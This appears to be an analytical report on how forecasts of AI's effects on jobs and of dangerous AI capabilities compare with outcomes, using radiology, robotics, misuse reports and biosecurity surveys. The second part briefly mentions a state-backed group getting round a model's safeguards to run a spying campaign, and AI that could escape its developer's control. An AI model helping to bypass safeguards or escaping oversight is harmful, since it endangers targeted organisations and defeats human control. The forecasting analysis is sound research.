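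## Finding the step at which each forecast failed

A forecast about jobs rests on several assumptions, and a wrong result doesn't show which of them failed. A forecast can also be right even though one of its assumptions was wrong. Frey and Osborne correctly predicted that software developers would keep their jobs, but they were wrong that machines would struggle with the work.

### Four questions, in order

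To diagnose a miss, ask these questions in order and note the first "no":

1. **Capability.** Did AI become able to do the task when the forecaster expected?
2. **Reliability.** Did it fail rarely enough for the place where people would use it?
3. **Use.** Were organisations allowed to use it, and did they want to?
4. **Jobs.** Did employment, hiring or pay then change as the forecaster assumed?

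The order matters because evidence about a later step, such as the number of truck drivers, means little until the earlier steps have happened. *Position* (Lee, 2026) draws similar distinctions and stresses that capability does not imply adoption.

Capability and reliability are easy to confuse. A test score measures how often a system succeeds, but a manager also needs to know when it will fail. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes that business leaders often rank reliability above cost or capability as a barrier to using AI, and argues that the real problem is a lack of predictability. A hospital can work around software that always fails on blurred scans more easily than software that fails on one scan in ten for no visible reason.

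Reliability also depends on the people using the system. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which breast-screening specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68 percent. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

At the jobs step, cause and effect can be reversed because, as Lee points out, labour shortages can lead firms to invest in AI. A shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a good reason to buy software and can also raise radiologists' pay, so AI use and pay could rise together without this being evidence that AI creates jobs.

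### Where the scored forecasts failed

The table leaves out forecasts that are not yet due, such as those about truck drivers' jobs, and those that nobody can resolve.

| First step that failed | Forecast | AI or its effect came | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2016 survey: publishable theorems in 2059 | Sooner | AI settled famous open problems in 2026 |
| Capability | Frey and Osborne: writers, artists and developers safe | Sooner | AI does much of the creative part |
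| Capability | McKinsey: expertise hard to automate, education last | Sooner | Office industries and education lead in AI use |
| Capability | 2016 survey: folding laundry by about 2022 | Later | No robot had met the standard by early 2023 |
| Capability | Tesla: coast-to-coast drive by the end of 2017 | Later | Tesla postponed the trip |
| Capability | Hinton: better than radiologists within five years | Later | No system could read a normal day's scans in 2021 |
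| Capability | IBM: Watson to earn $10 billion a year within a decade | Later | Its cancer product gave some unsafe advice |
| Reliability | Ford and Lyft: driverless ride-hailing by 2021 | Later | Cars coped with one small area years before big cities |
| Use | PwC: first wave to peak by the early 2020s | Later | Suitable software existed, but few firms used AI |
| Jobs | World Economic Forum: 4.8 million fewer office jobs by 2020 | Later | Firms had the technology, but US office work kept growing slightly |

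Seven of the ten forecasts failed at the capability step. Few of the ten fit the defence that forecasters often give for a miss, that the technology was ready but people were slow to use it.

The placements of the PwC and World Economic Forum forecasts are the least certain, because neither forecast was only about AI. Hinton's placement depends on what he meant. If he meant finding one disease in one kind of image, AI had the capability by 2017 and the forecast failed at reliability, since accuracy often fell at other hospitals. Mousa reports that 38 percent of the 2024 models whose makers gave the number of test sites were tested on data from only one hospital.

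Checking the remaining steps after the first "no" can reveal further failures. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would probably have failed at the jobs step even if the software had arrived on time, because reading scans took up only about a third of a hospital radiologist's day.

### Text was plentiful and robot data was not

AI mastered mathematics and writing earlier than forecast and laundry later, so general optimism or pessimism about AI can't explain the capability errors. The amount of training data might explain them. People had already written vast quantities of text and code for their own purposes, and one general method could learn from all of it, even picking up skills that had seemed to need explicit rules. *Teach and Grow* (2026) contrasts this with robotics, where much of the useful data doesn't exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulation.

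The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large model of language and images. The largest set of robot data reported at the time covered about one year. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop a glass. YouTube has some 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover finger movements from it precisely enough to train robots.

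Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build this idea into an economic model. A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine produces more per dollar than a worker does:

machine output / machine cost > worker output / wage

Data raises the machine's output, so tasks with plenty of data tend to be automated first. Data from one task can also improve performance on related tasks, so a closely connected group of data-rich tasks can be automated quickly, while tasks with weak links to the group are automated later. This resembles what has happened to office work and manual work since 2022, but the economists published the model in 2026, so the resemblance doesn't count as a successful prediction.

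The main rival explanation for slow robots is their hands. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Having a person operate the robot remotely is one way to tell which explanation is right. If the person can fold laundry through the robot's hands as fast as a shop employee, the hands are good enough and the software needs to improve. Otherwise, more data won't solve the problem.

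The growth of robot data provides another test, because if data is the main constraint, robots should be getting noticeably better at handling objects. *Physical AI* (2026) lists a company with over 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours. But 31 years is only about one three-thousandth of Goldberg's figure for text and images, and *Physical AI* warns that robot recordings are so alike that much of a dataset behaves like repeated data, from which models soon stop learning much.

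A lack of data can't be the only reason self-driving cars were slow to spread. Waymo's cars collect huge amounts of data every day and could drive themselves in one small area by 2019, but they still took years to expand.

### Costly errors or restrictive rules

The same accuracy can be fine in one business and unacceptable in another because some errors do much more harm than others. Someone can rewrite a chatbot's bad paragraph, but a self-driving car that makes a bad turn can kill people. If a program saves $5 per use but makes one extra serious error per thousand uses, it is worth using only if each such error costs less than $5 × 1,000 = $5,000.

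One way to test this explanation is to compare jobs that suit software about equally well but differ in how much harm a mistake can do. Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. Both jobs involve sorting digital material, but a platform can restore a wrongly deleted post, whereas the harm from a missed cancer may be permanent. One comparison is weak evidence, and the two jobs also differ in their rules.

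Rules are hard to separate from errors because rules exist partly to prevent errors. The US regulator requires companies to prove that software that reads scans without a doctor will refuse any scan outside its competence. It also requires new approval when a company retrains an approved model. One malpractice insurer has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Gans points out that the insurers' reluctance is a response to a real risk, so repealing a regulation wouldn't remove it.

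People who know the field disagree about which step is holding back AI in radiology. Katz, the New York hospital chief, blames the rules. *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, a commentary in AuntMinnie, replies that AI isn't ready to replace radiologists at any meaningful scale. A change in the law in one state or country would help settle the matter. If hospitals there stopped paying people to read most scans and patients did no worse, Katz would be right. If hospitals carried on as before, the rules were probably not the main obstacle.

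### What happens to jobs when AI does 40 percent of the tasks

Even when organisations use AI widely, two things can protect jobs. The job may include tasks that the forecaster ignored, and cheaper work may attract more customers. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, provides a simple way to calculate the effect of demand:

employment = amount demanded at the new price / output per worker

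Suppose 1,000 people do a job and AI takes over tasks that fill 40 percent of their time. The other tasks take as long as before, so each unit of output needs 0.6 times as much labour. Assume AI costs almost nothing, labour is the only other cost, and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then also falls to 0.6 times its old level.

The size of the response is the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity, demand grows by a factor of 0.6^(−ε), and

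jobs = 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε)

If demand responds weakly (ε = 0.5), output rises by 29 percent and 775 jobs remain. If it responds strongly (ε = 1.5), output more than doubles and the number of jobs rises to 1,291. The same AI doing the same tasks can therefore cut employment by more than a fifth or raise it by more than a quarter, depending on demand. Employment stays the same when ε is exactly 1.

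The calculation also shows how much each omission matters. A forecaster who thought AI would do the whole job would predict no jobs. One who counted the remaining tasks but ignored demand would predict 600. Including demand raises the prediction from 600 to 775 or 1,291.

The assumption about prices is generous to workers. If labour makes up only half of the price and other costs don't change, the price falls to 0.8 instead of 0.6:

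| Labour's share of the price | Demand response | New price | New output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Weak (0.5) | 0.60 | 1.29 | 775 |
| All | Strong (1.5) | 0.60 | 2.15 | 1,291 |
| Half | Weak (0.5) | 0.80 | 1.12 | 671 |
| Half | Strong (1.5) | 0.80 | 1.40 | 839 |

Employment now falls in both cases, and ε would have to be about 2.3 to keep it constant. The effect would be similar if firms kept the savings as profit.

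In the past, demand has grown enough to raise employment even as workers became more productive. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment grew. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand was 2.13 in 1810 and only 0.02 in 1995. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains that the average adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century, and that most people had full closets by the mid-twentieth. Growth in a job such as radiology may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once people have all the scans they want. Bank teller jobs also grew for a time after cash machines spread, because the machines made branches cheaper and banks opened many more of them, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2016).

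The 40 percent figure also leaves out some difficulties. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the share of steps AI can do is a misleading guide when the steps depend on one another. A worker can hand AI four consecutive steps and check the result once, but if the four are scattered through the day, the worker has to check and restart each time, which uses up some of the savings. The remaining human tasks can also become more valuable. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), describes production as a chain in which one failed step ruins the product, so making some steps more reliable increases the value of doing the others well.

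Jobs are rarely automated completely. Bessen followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance was largely due to automation. If AI ever does every task in a job, the formula no longer applies, because customers' demand for the product no longer creates demand for workers.

Records of output and working time can separate the two explanations. If demand saved the jobs, people must be buying more. If overlooked tasks saved them, workers should be spending a larger share of the day on those tasks, even where output is flat. Radiology shows signs of both, but the rise in scans is easier to document. That rise also affects other jobs, such as those of the imaging technologists who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of these technologists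 at 600.

### Do forecasters overestimate the short run?

Amara's law is a popular summary of such records. It holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, a think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978 and quotes a similar maxim from 1965.

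The law is hard to refute as long as nobody defines the short run. Ridley makes it more precise in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, suggesting that people expect too much in the first ten years, too little over twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. He also applied it to self-driving cars, predicting reports after ten years that the cars had disappointed and that there were more driving jobs than ever, and then, ten years later, cars "popping up everywhere". The first part of that forecast has held up fairly well.

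The forecasts by Ford, Lyft and the World Economic Forum fit the law too, as does Hinton's five-year deadline. So does *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

Forecasts of what AI can do with text, code and mathematics contradict the first half of the law. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and most experts had expected too little. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers,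 the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The second half does not hold for some of the field's founders, who badly overestimated long-run progress. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

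Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) explains the law by arguing that technologists concentrate on the technology, so at first they overlook obstacles such as procurement, training and incompatible systems, and later they overlook how thousands of small adaptations add up. These factors affect when a technology is put to use, which makes Amara's law a reasonable warning about companies' launch dates. But a model can prove a theorem without going through procurement, so there is no reason to expect forecasts of what AI will be able to do to follow the same pattern.

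### The danger of explaining everything afterwards

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was predictable all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Mousa lists the features that made radiology look ideal for automation: digital images, pattern recognition and clear benchmarks. If radiologists had lost their jobs, commentators would now be citing those features as the obvious reason. Because radiologists kept their jobs, commentators instead cite liability, demand and the tasks radiologists do besides reading images, but these reasons don't explain much, since the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

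Gans found Hinton's argument compelling in 2016. Years later he worried that he and his co-authors had simply repeated it in their book *Prediction Machines*. When he checked, he found they had listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, including choosing the image and overriding the machine. Because they wrote the list before the outcome was known, it is better evidence of foresight than anything he could have written in 2025.

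The table's ten rows also contain perhaps five or six independent cases. The three rows in which capability came sooner than forecast largely reflect the same surprise, the success of language models. Tesla, Ford and Lyft were all betting on the same technology, and PwC started from the Oxford workshop's labels. With at least as many explanations as cases, it is easy to find a story that fits them all.

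The surprise was hard to foresee in useful detail. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already published the key paper. He was right on both counts, but he says he had no idea it would be language models. He could not have worked out from the date alone that translators would be affected before truck drivers.

The best protection is to use each explanation to predict cases that are still open, and to write the predictions down now. If a lack of data is holding robots back, they should reach the laundry milestone after the datasets grow, without needing better hands. If demand protects radiologists, the number of radiologists should stop growing soon after the number of scans does. If rules are the main obstacle to driverless taxis, ridership should rise quickly in the California counties that the state opened to Waymo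 in August 2026, while a slow rise would point to cost or reliability.

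## Using the record to judge forecasts of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an AI ability that could cause severe harm, such as finding serious software flaws, aiding biological attacks or acting outside human control. People have forecast such abilities for about as long as they have forecast job losses to deep learning, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to pass tests of these abilities later than it did, as they did with mathematics and writing. The slow adoption of capable software in hospitals and taxis is less reassuring here, because someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't need a licence, an insurer or customers.

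### The misuse report of 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. The 26 contributors came from universities, AI companies and policy groups. They considered only technology that already existed or was "plausible in the next 5 years", and they sorted it into digital, physical and political threats.

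Most of the report is hard to score. It lists 19 scenarios, but Brundage and colleagues wrote that these were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". In their summary, however, they said they expected six kinds of novel attack, and those six are a fair selection to score. They are deployment forecasts because they concern attackers using AI. None has a probability, so the scores below assume 90 percent for each. A five-year deadline would be February 2023. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, one co-author spoke of "the next five to ten years", which would extend the deadline to February 2028.

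| Attack they expected | By February 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with synthetic speech | Yes | Yes |
| Automated hacking | No well-documented case | Yes |
| Attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems | Mostly researchers' demonstrations | Yes |
| Making self-driving vehicles crash | No well-documented case | No well-documented case |
| Swarms of thousands of tiny drones | No well-documented case | No well-documented case |
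| Manipulation based on analysing people's moods and beliefs | Unresolvable | Unresolvable |

The first forecast came true early. In 2019 an insurer reported that fraudsters had imitated a chief executive's voice to take about $240,000 from a British energy company. The next two came true after the five-year deadline. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had got round its model's safeguards and used the model for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The last forecast can't be resolved because a persuasive message looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Brundage and colleagues saw the same problem with cyberattacks. In a survey they cite, 62 percent of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year, and it is still hard to tell whether they were right.

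Excluding the unresolvable forecast, the Brier score at the five-year deadline is (0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.65. By December 2026 the score has improved to (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33, which is still worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The three digital forecasts now score 0.01 each, and the two physical ones score 0.81 each. Misuse has followed the same order as work, with software first and robots later.

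These verdicts are rough. Brundage and colleagues gave the two physical attacks only as examples, so a lenient scorer could look for similar ones. They also made the forecasts conditional on nobody developing adequate defences, which could excuse a miss. But defences probably don't explain the lack of attacks on self-driving cars, since until recently there were hardly any to attack.

The scenarios they declined to call forecasts include realistic fake videos of state leaders. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and fooled few people. Misuse was easy to find soon after the first deadline. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) analyses 200 media reports of misuse or demonstrations of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. None of the 19 scenarios is about biology, which later forecasters treated as one of the main dangers.

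Brundage and colleagues did better on what AI would be able to do. In 2016 the US military's research agency held a contest in which programs attacked each other and defended themselves. The winner then did badly against human experts, but Brundage and colleagues expected such programs to improve rapidly. In December 2026 two OpenAI models completed the hardest test from Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulation of the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that AI progress had changed the risk for all organisations.

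### Forecasts made since 2022

Forecasts with numbers and dates have become much more common, so the evidence is now better than a handful of scenarios. In the largest early exercise, a 2022 tournament, 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and finished a month before ChatGPT came out.

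The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and AI experts gave them 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

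General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because the same groups were too optimistic about green energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts, but it showed no sign of being more accurate than extending the trend.

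People who follow AI closely have since made better forecasts of how AI would score on standard tests. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly. They were therefore much more likely than most people to expect rapid progress.

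| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
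| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Where two starting values appear, a new OpenAI model raised the score during the survey.

Of the five tests, respondents missed by the most on the one about hacking. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on some respondents' explanations. Some judged how hard the test seemed instead of extending the past trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because regulators might take an interest.

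Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how risky its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26, about the same as for always answering 50 percent. The weapons forecast accounts for most of the error. Many respondents doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expertise. The ratings are OpenAI's judgement of its own models, though, and a higher rating does not mean anyone was harmed.

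Todd reached a similar conclusion about tests when he scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 23 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

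Official assessments can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that if the trend of the previous six years continued, by 2027 or 2028 AI could complete software projects that take people hours, with an 80 percent success rate. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours at that rate by April. Other forecasts have overestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would solve 85 percent of SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent, as Lifland and Kokotajlo concede.

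### Passing a virology test and helping in a laboratory

Biology has the best evidence on whether AI test scores lead to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. Respondents also gave estimates assuming that AI reached various levels of ability. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5 percent.

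The questions on that test are about solving practical problems with laboratory experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts on questions in their fields. Most people in the survey had expected AI to match the top team after 2030, but it did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

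The two risk estimates show how unlikely this seemed. If a forecaster gives probability p to AI matching the virologists by early 2026, the overall risk has to be at least p × 1.5 percent. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3 percent must therefore think that p is at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20 percent. (This holds for one person with both opinions, and only roughly for a group's medians.)

Forecasters made the opposite mistake in predicting whether AI would help beginners in the laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* what 77 forecasters expected.

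| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With 153 people in two groups of about equal size, these results amount to roughly five successes without AI and four with it. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit, but its results count against the median forecast, which implied about twenty successes with AI. The models of late 2026 are also much better than the ones Active Site tested, so we can infer little from the trial about what beginners can do now.

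The virology test measures knowledge, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that it does not measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A beginner with good advice still has to do the work by hand. Virologists' forecasts for the trial were the worst of any group, although they might have been expected to know this best.

The two surveys also seem inconsistent. Parry and colleagues questioned their forecasters after AI had matched the virologists, so the first survey suggests an estimated epidemic risk of about 1.5 percent. Their median was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent after they saw the trial's results. These forecasters were not the ones in the first survey, and they were asked about a slightly broader event, which could explain some of the gap. But people may also predict that a test result would raise their estimate of the risk, then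 not raise it when the result arrives.

### Barriers that stop companies and barriers that stop attackers

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical AI that matches doctors in research often takes another three to five years to reach wide use because hospitals need regulatory approval, training and new procedures. Most of these requirements exist to prevent harm or satisfy customers, so they do little to slow someone who intends harm, or a developer that uses a new model inside its own company.

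| Barrier | Ordinary business | One person misusing AI | A developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Often years | Little protection | Little protection |
| Liability and insurance | Strong | Little protection | Some, if outsiders could be hurt |
| Customers' demand | Strong | None | None |
| Unreliable results | Strong | Weak if failed attempts cost little | Partial, since staff can check the work |
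| Materials, equipment and manual skill | Varies | Strong for biology, weak for software | Weak for software |
| Other people's defences | Rarely matter | Often strong | Depends on internal controls |

The number of people who have to act matters as well. AI changes an industry only when thousands of organisations adopt it, but one misuser can cause serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 groups want to use AI for some crime and each has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

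1 − 0.999^2000 = 0.86

A deployment forecast that measured the share of groups succeeding would put this at 0.1 percent and call it negligible.

A given success rate also means something different for misuse than for ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that 80 percent is probably too low for AI to work alone in many professions. But fraudsters already profit at far lower rates. Brundage and colleagues observed that mass scam emails make money even though nearly all of them fail. Unreliability protects people better when each attempt is expensive or likely to get the attacker caught.

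AI companies already use AI to write training code and generate data for new models, so if a model became able to do most AI research, its developer could put it to work the same day. Outsiders might not find out until months later. Years passed between a working robotaxi and a robotaxi industry, but forecasters can't assume a similar delay once AI is able to speed up its own development or escape its developer's control.

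Attackers face obstacles of their own. A biological attack requires materials and practical skill, and Active Site's novices lacked the skill even when they had all the lab supplies they needed. Defenders can also use AI. Brundage and colleagues cited spam filters as a defence that one large company can build for everyone, though they worried about small firms and poor countries that can't afford their own protection.

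Policy can change a harm forecast without affecting what AI can do, so a forecast that gives only the date of a capability leaves out the effect of policy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI let half of non-experts make a living influenza virus. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic rose from 0.3 to 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. On these estimates, the two measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of added risk, or about 90 percent.

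Some researchers now forecast harm separately. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* contains nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that relies on AI might happen.

### A worked adjustment

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a panel's median forecast is six years until AI can do some dangerous task that involves only text and code. Taken at face value, that forecast gives a date of the end of 2032.

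The first adjustment is for pace. A factor of 1.5, which Levermore used to test the 2016 survey, is a reasonable start. If progress is 1.5 times as fast as the panel expects, the capability takes 6 / 1.5 = 4 years to arrive. If progress is 1.5 times slower, it takes 6 × 1.5 = 9 years. Errors of this size happen, since progress at 65 percent of *AI 2027*'s pace stretches its timetable by a factor of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5.

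Forecasts about text and code need a wider range on the early side. The 2016 researchers expected AI to take nearly four times as long as it did to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and the biosecurity experts were off by a larger factor on the virology test. Dividing the six years by 4 puts the early end of the range at a year and a half.

The time from capability to harm needs its own estimate, preferably from people who know the relevant crimes and defences. They might, for example, expect the first serious incident three years after the capability, but think it could take as little as one year or as long as eight.

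| Capability forecast | Capability arrives | Harm after 1 year | Harm after 3 years | Harm after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too late by a factor of 4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 |
| Too late by a factor of 1.5 | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2033 | End of 2038 |
| Right | End of 2032 | End of 2033 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 |
| Too early by a factor of 1.5 | End of 2035 | End of 2036 | End of 2038 | End of 2043 |

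The corners of the table are less likely than the middle, because both estimates would have to be far off at once. The harm may also never happen. If the specialists put the chance that it ever happens at 20 percent, and the median delay when it does is three years, the chance of harm by the end of 2035 in the "Right" row is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

The table is most useful for deciding when to act. If a defence takes four years to build, a government that plans for harm at the end of 2035 will start work at the end of 2031. In the second row, the first incident could happen that same month.

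### A checklist for reading such forecasts

1. **What event is the forecast about?** A test score, useful help to a beginner and an actual attack are different events, and forecasters have missed the first two in opposite directions.
2. **Has it already happened?** Compare the forecast with the newest results, since AI matched the virologists within months of a survey that expected this after 2030.
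3. **Does the task need hands or materials?** If text and code are enough, leave more room for an early date.
4. **What would a simple trend predict?** A forecaster who expects something much slower or faster should give a reason.
5. **Who has to act?** A single misuser or a developer can move much faster than an industry.
6. **Which defences does the forecast assume?** A harm forecast without any such assumption is hard to use or to score.
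7. **Would a different date change the decision?** If the same precaution makes sense in four years and in nine, there is no need to settle which is right.

### Objections and replies

This record is thin, with five resolvable forecasts from 2018, four AI questions from the tournament, a few dozen numbers from 2025, and one laboratory trial. Most of the early arrivals also share one cause, the success of language models. The factors of 1.5 and 4 are therefore better used to widen a range than to automatically move every date earlier. But a thin record also doesn't support confidence that a dangerous capability will arrive late.

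Forecasters may also have learned from their mistakes, in which case adjusting their new dates would correct the same error twice. Some evidence supports this. The 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, and Todd says his own forecasts improved once he realised that the faster progress since 2024 was continuing. However, the 421 were unusually inclined to expect fast progress, and they still underestimated hacking and weapons. Other panels may have updated less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked whether, in the next few years, AI could make six years' worth of progress in two. The median probability was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

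A third objection is that job forecasts are a poor comparison because employment depends on wages, demand and training, which have little to do with terrorism. This is right about the steps after a capability exists, and employment figures, such as the number of radiologists, are not a sound basis for estimating the time to an attack. The comparison is better for the capability itself, because a model that writes good code for a programmer can often write it for a criminal too. Like many of the job forecasts, the 2018 misuse forecasts were also wrong about machines that have to act in the physical world.

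The record helps least with the largest and most distant dangers. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on the risk of human extinction, so we can't yet use accuracy to decide whom to believe about that risk. Answers about distant events also depend on the wording of the question. After the tournament, about 26 percent of superforecasters gave at least an even chance that AI able to fully replace human labour would arrive by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

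More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent, and AI experts put it at 9 percent.
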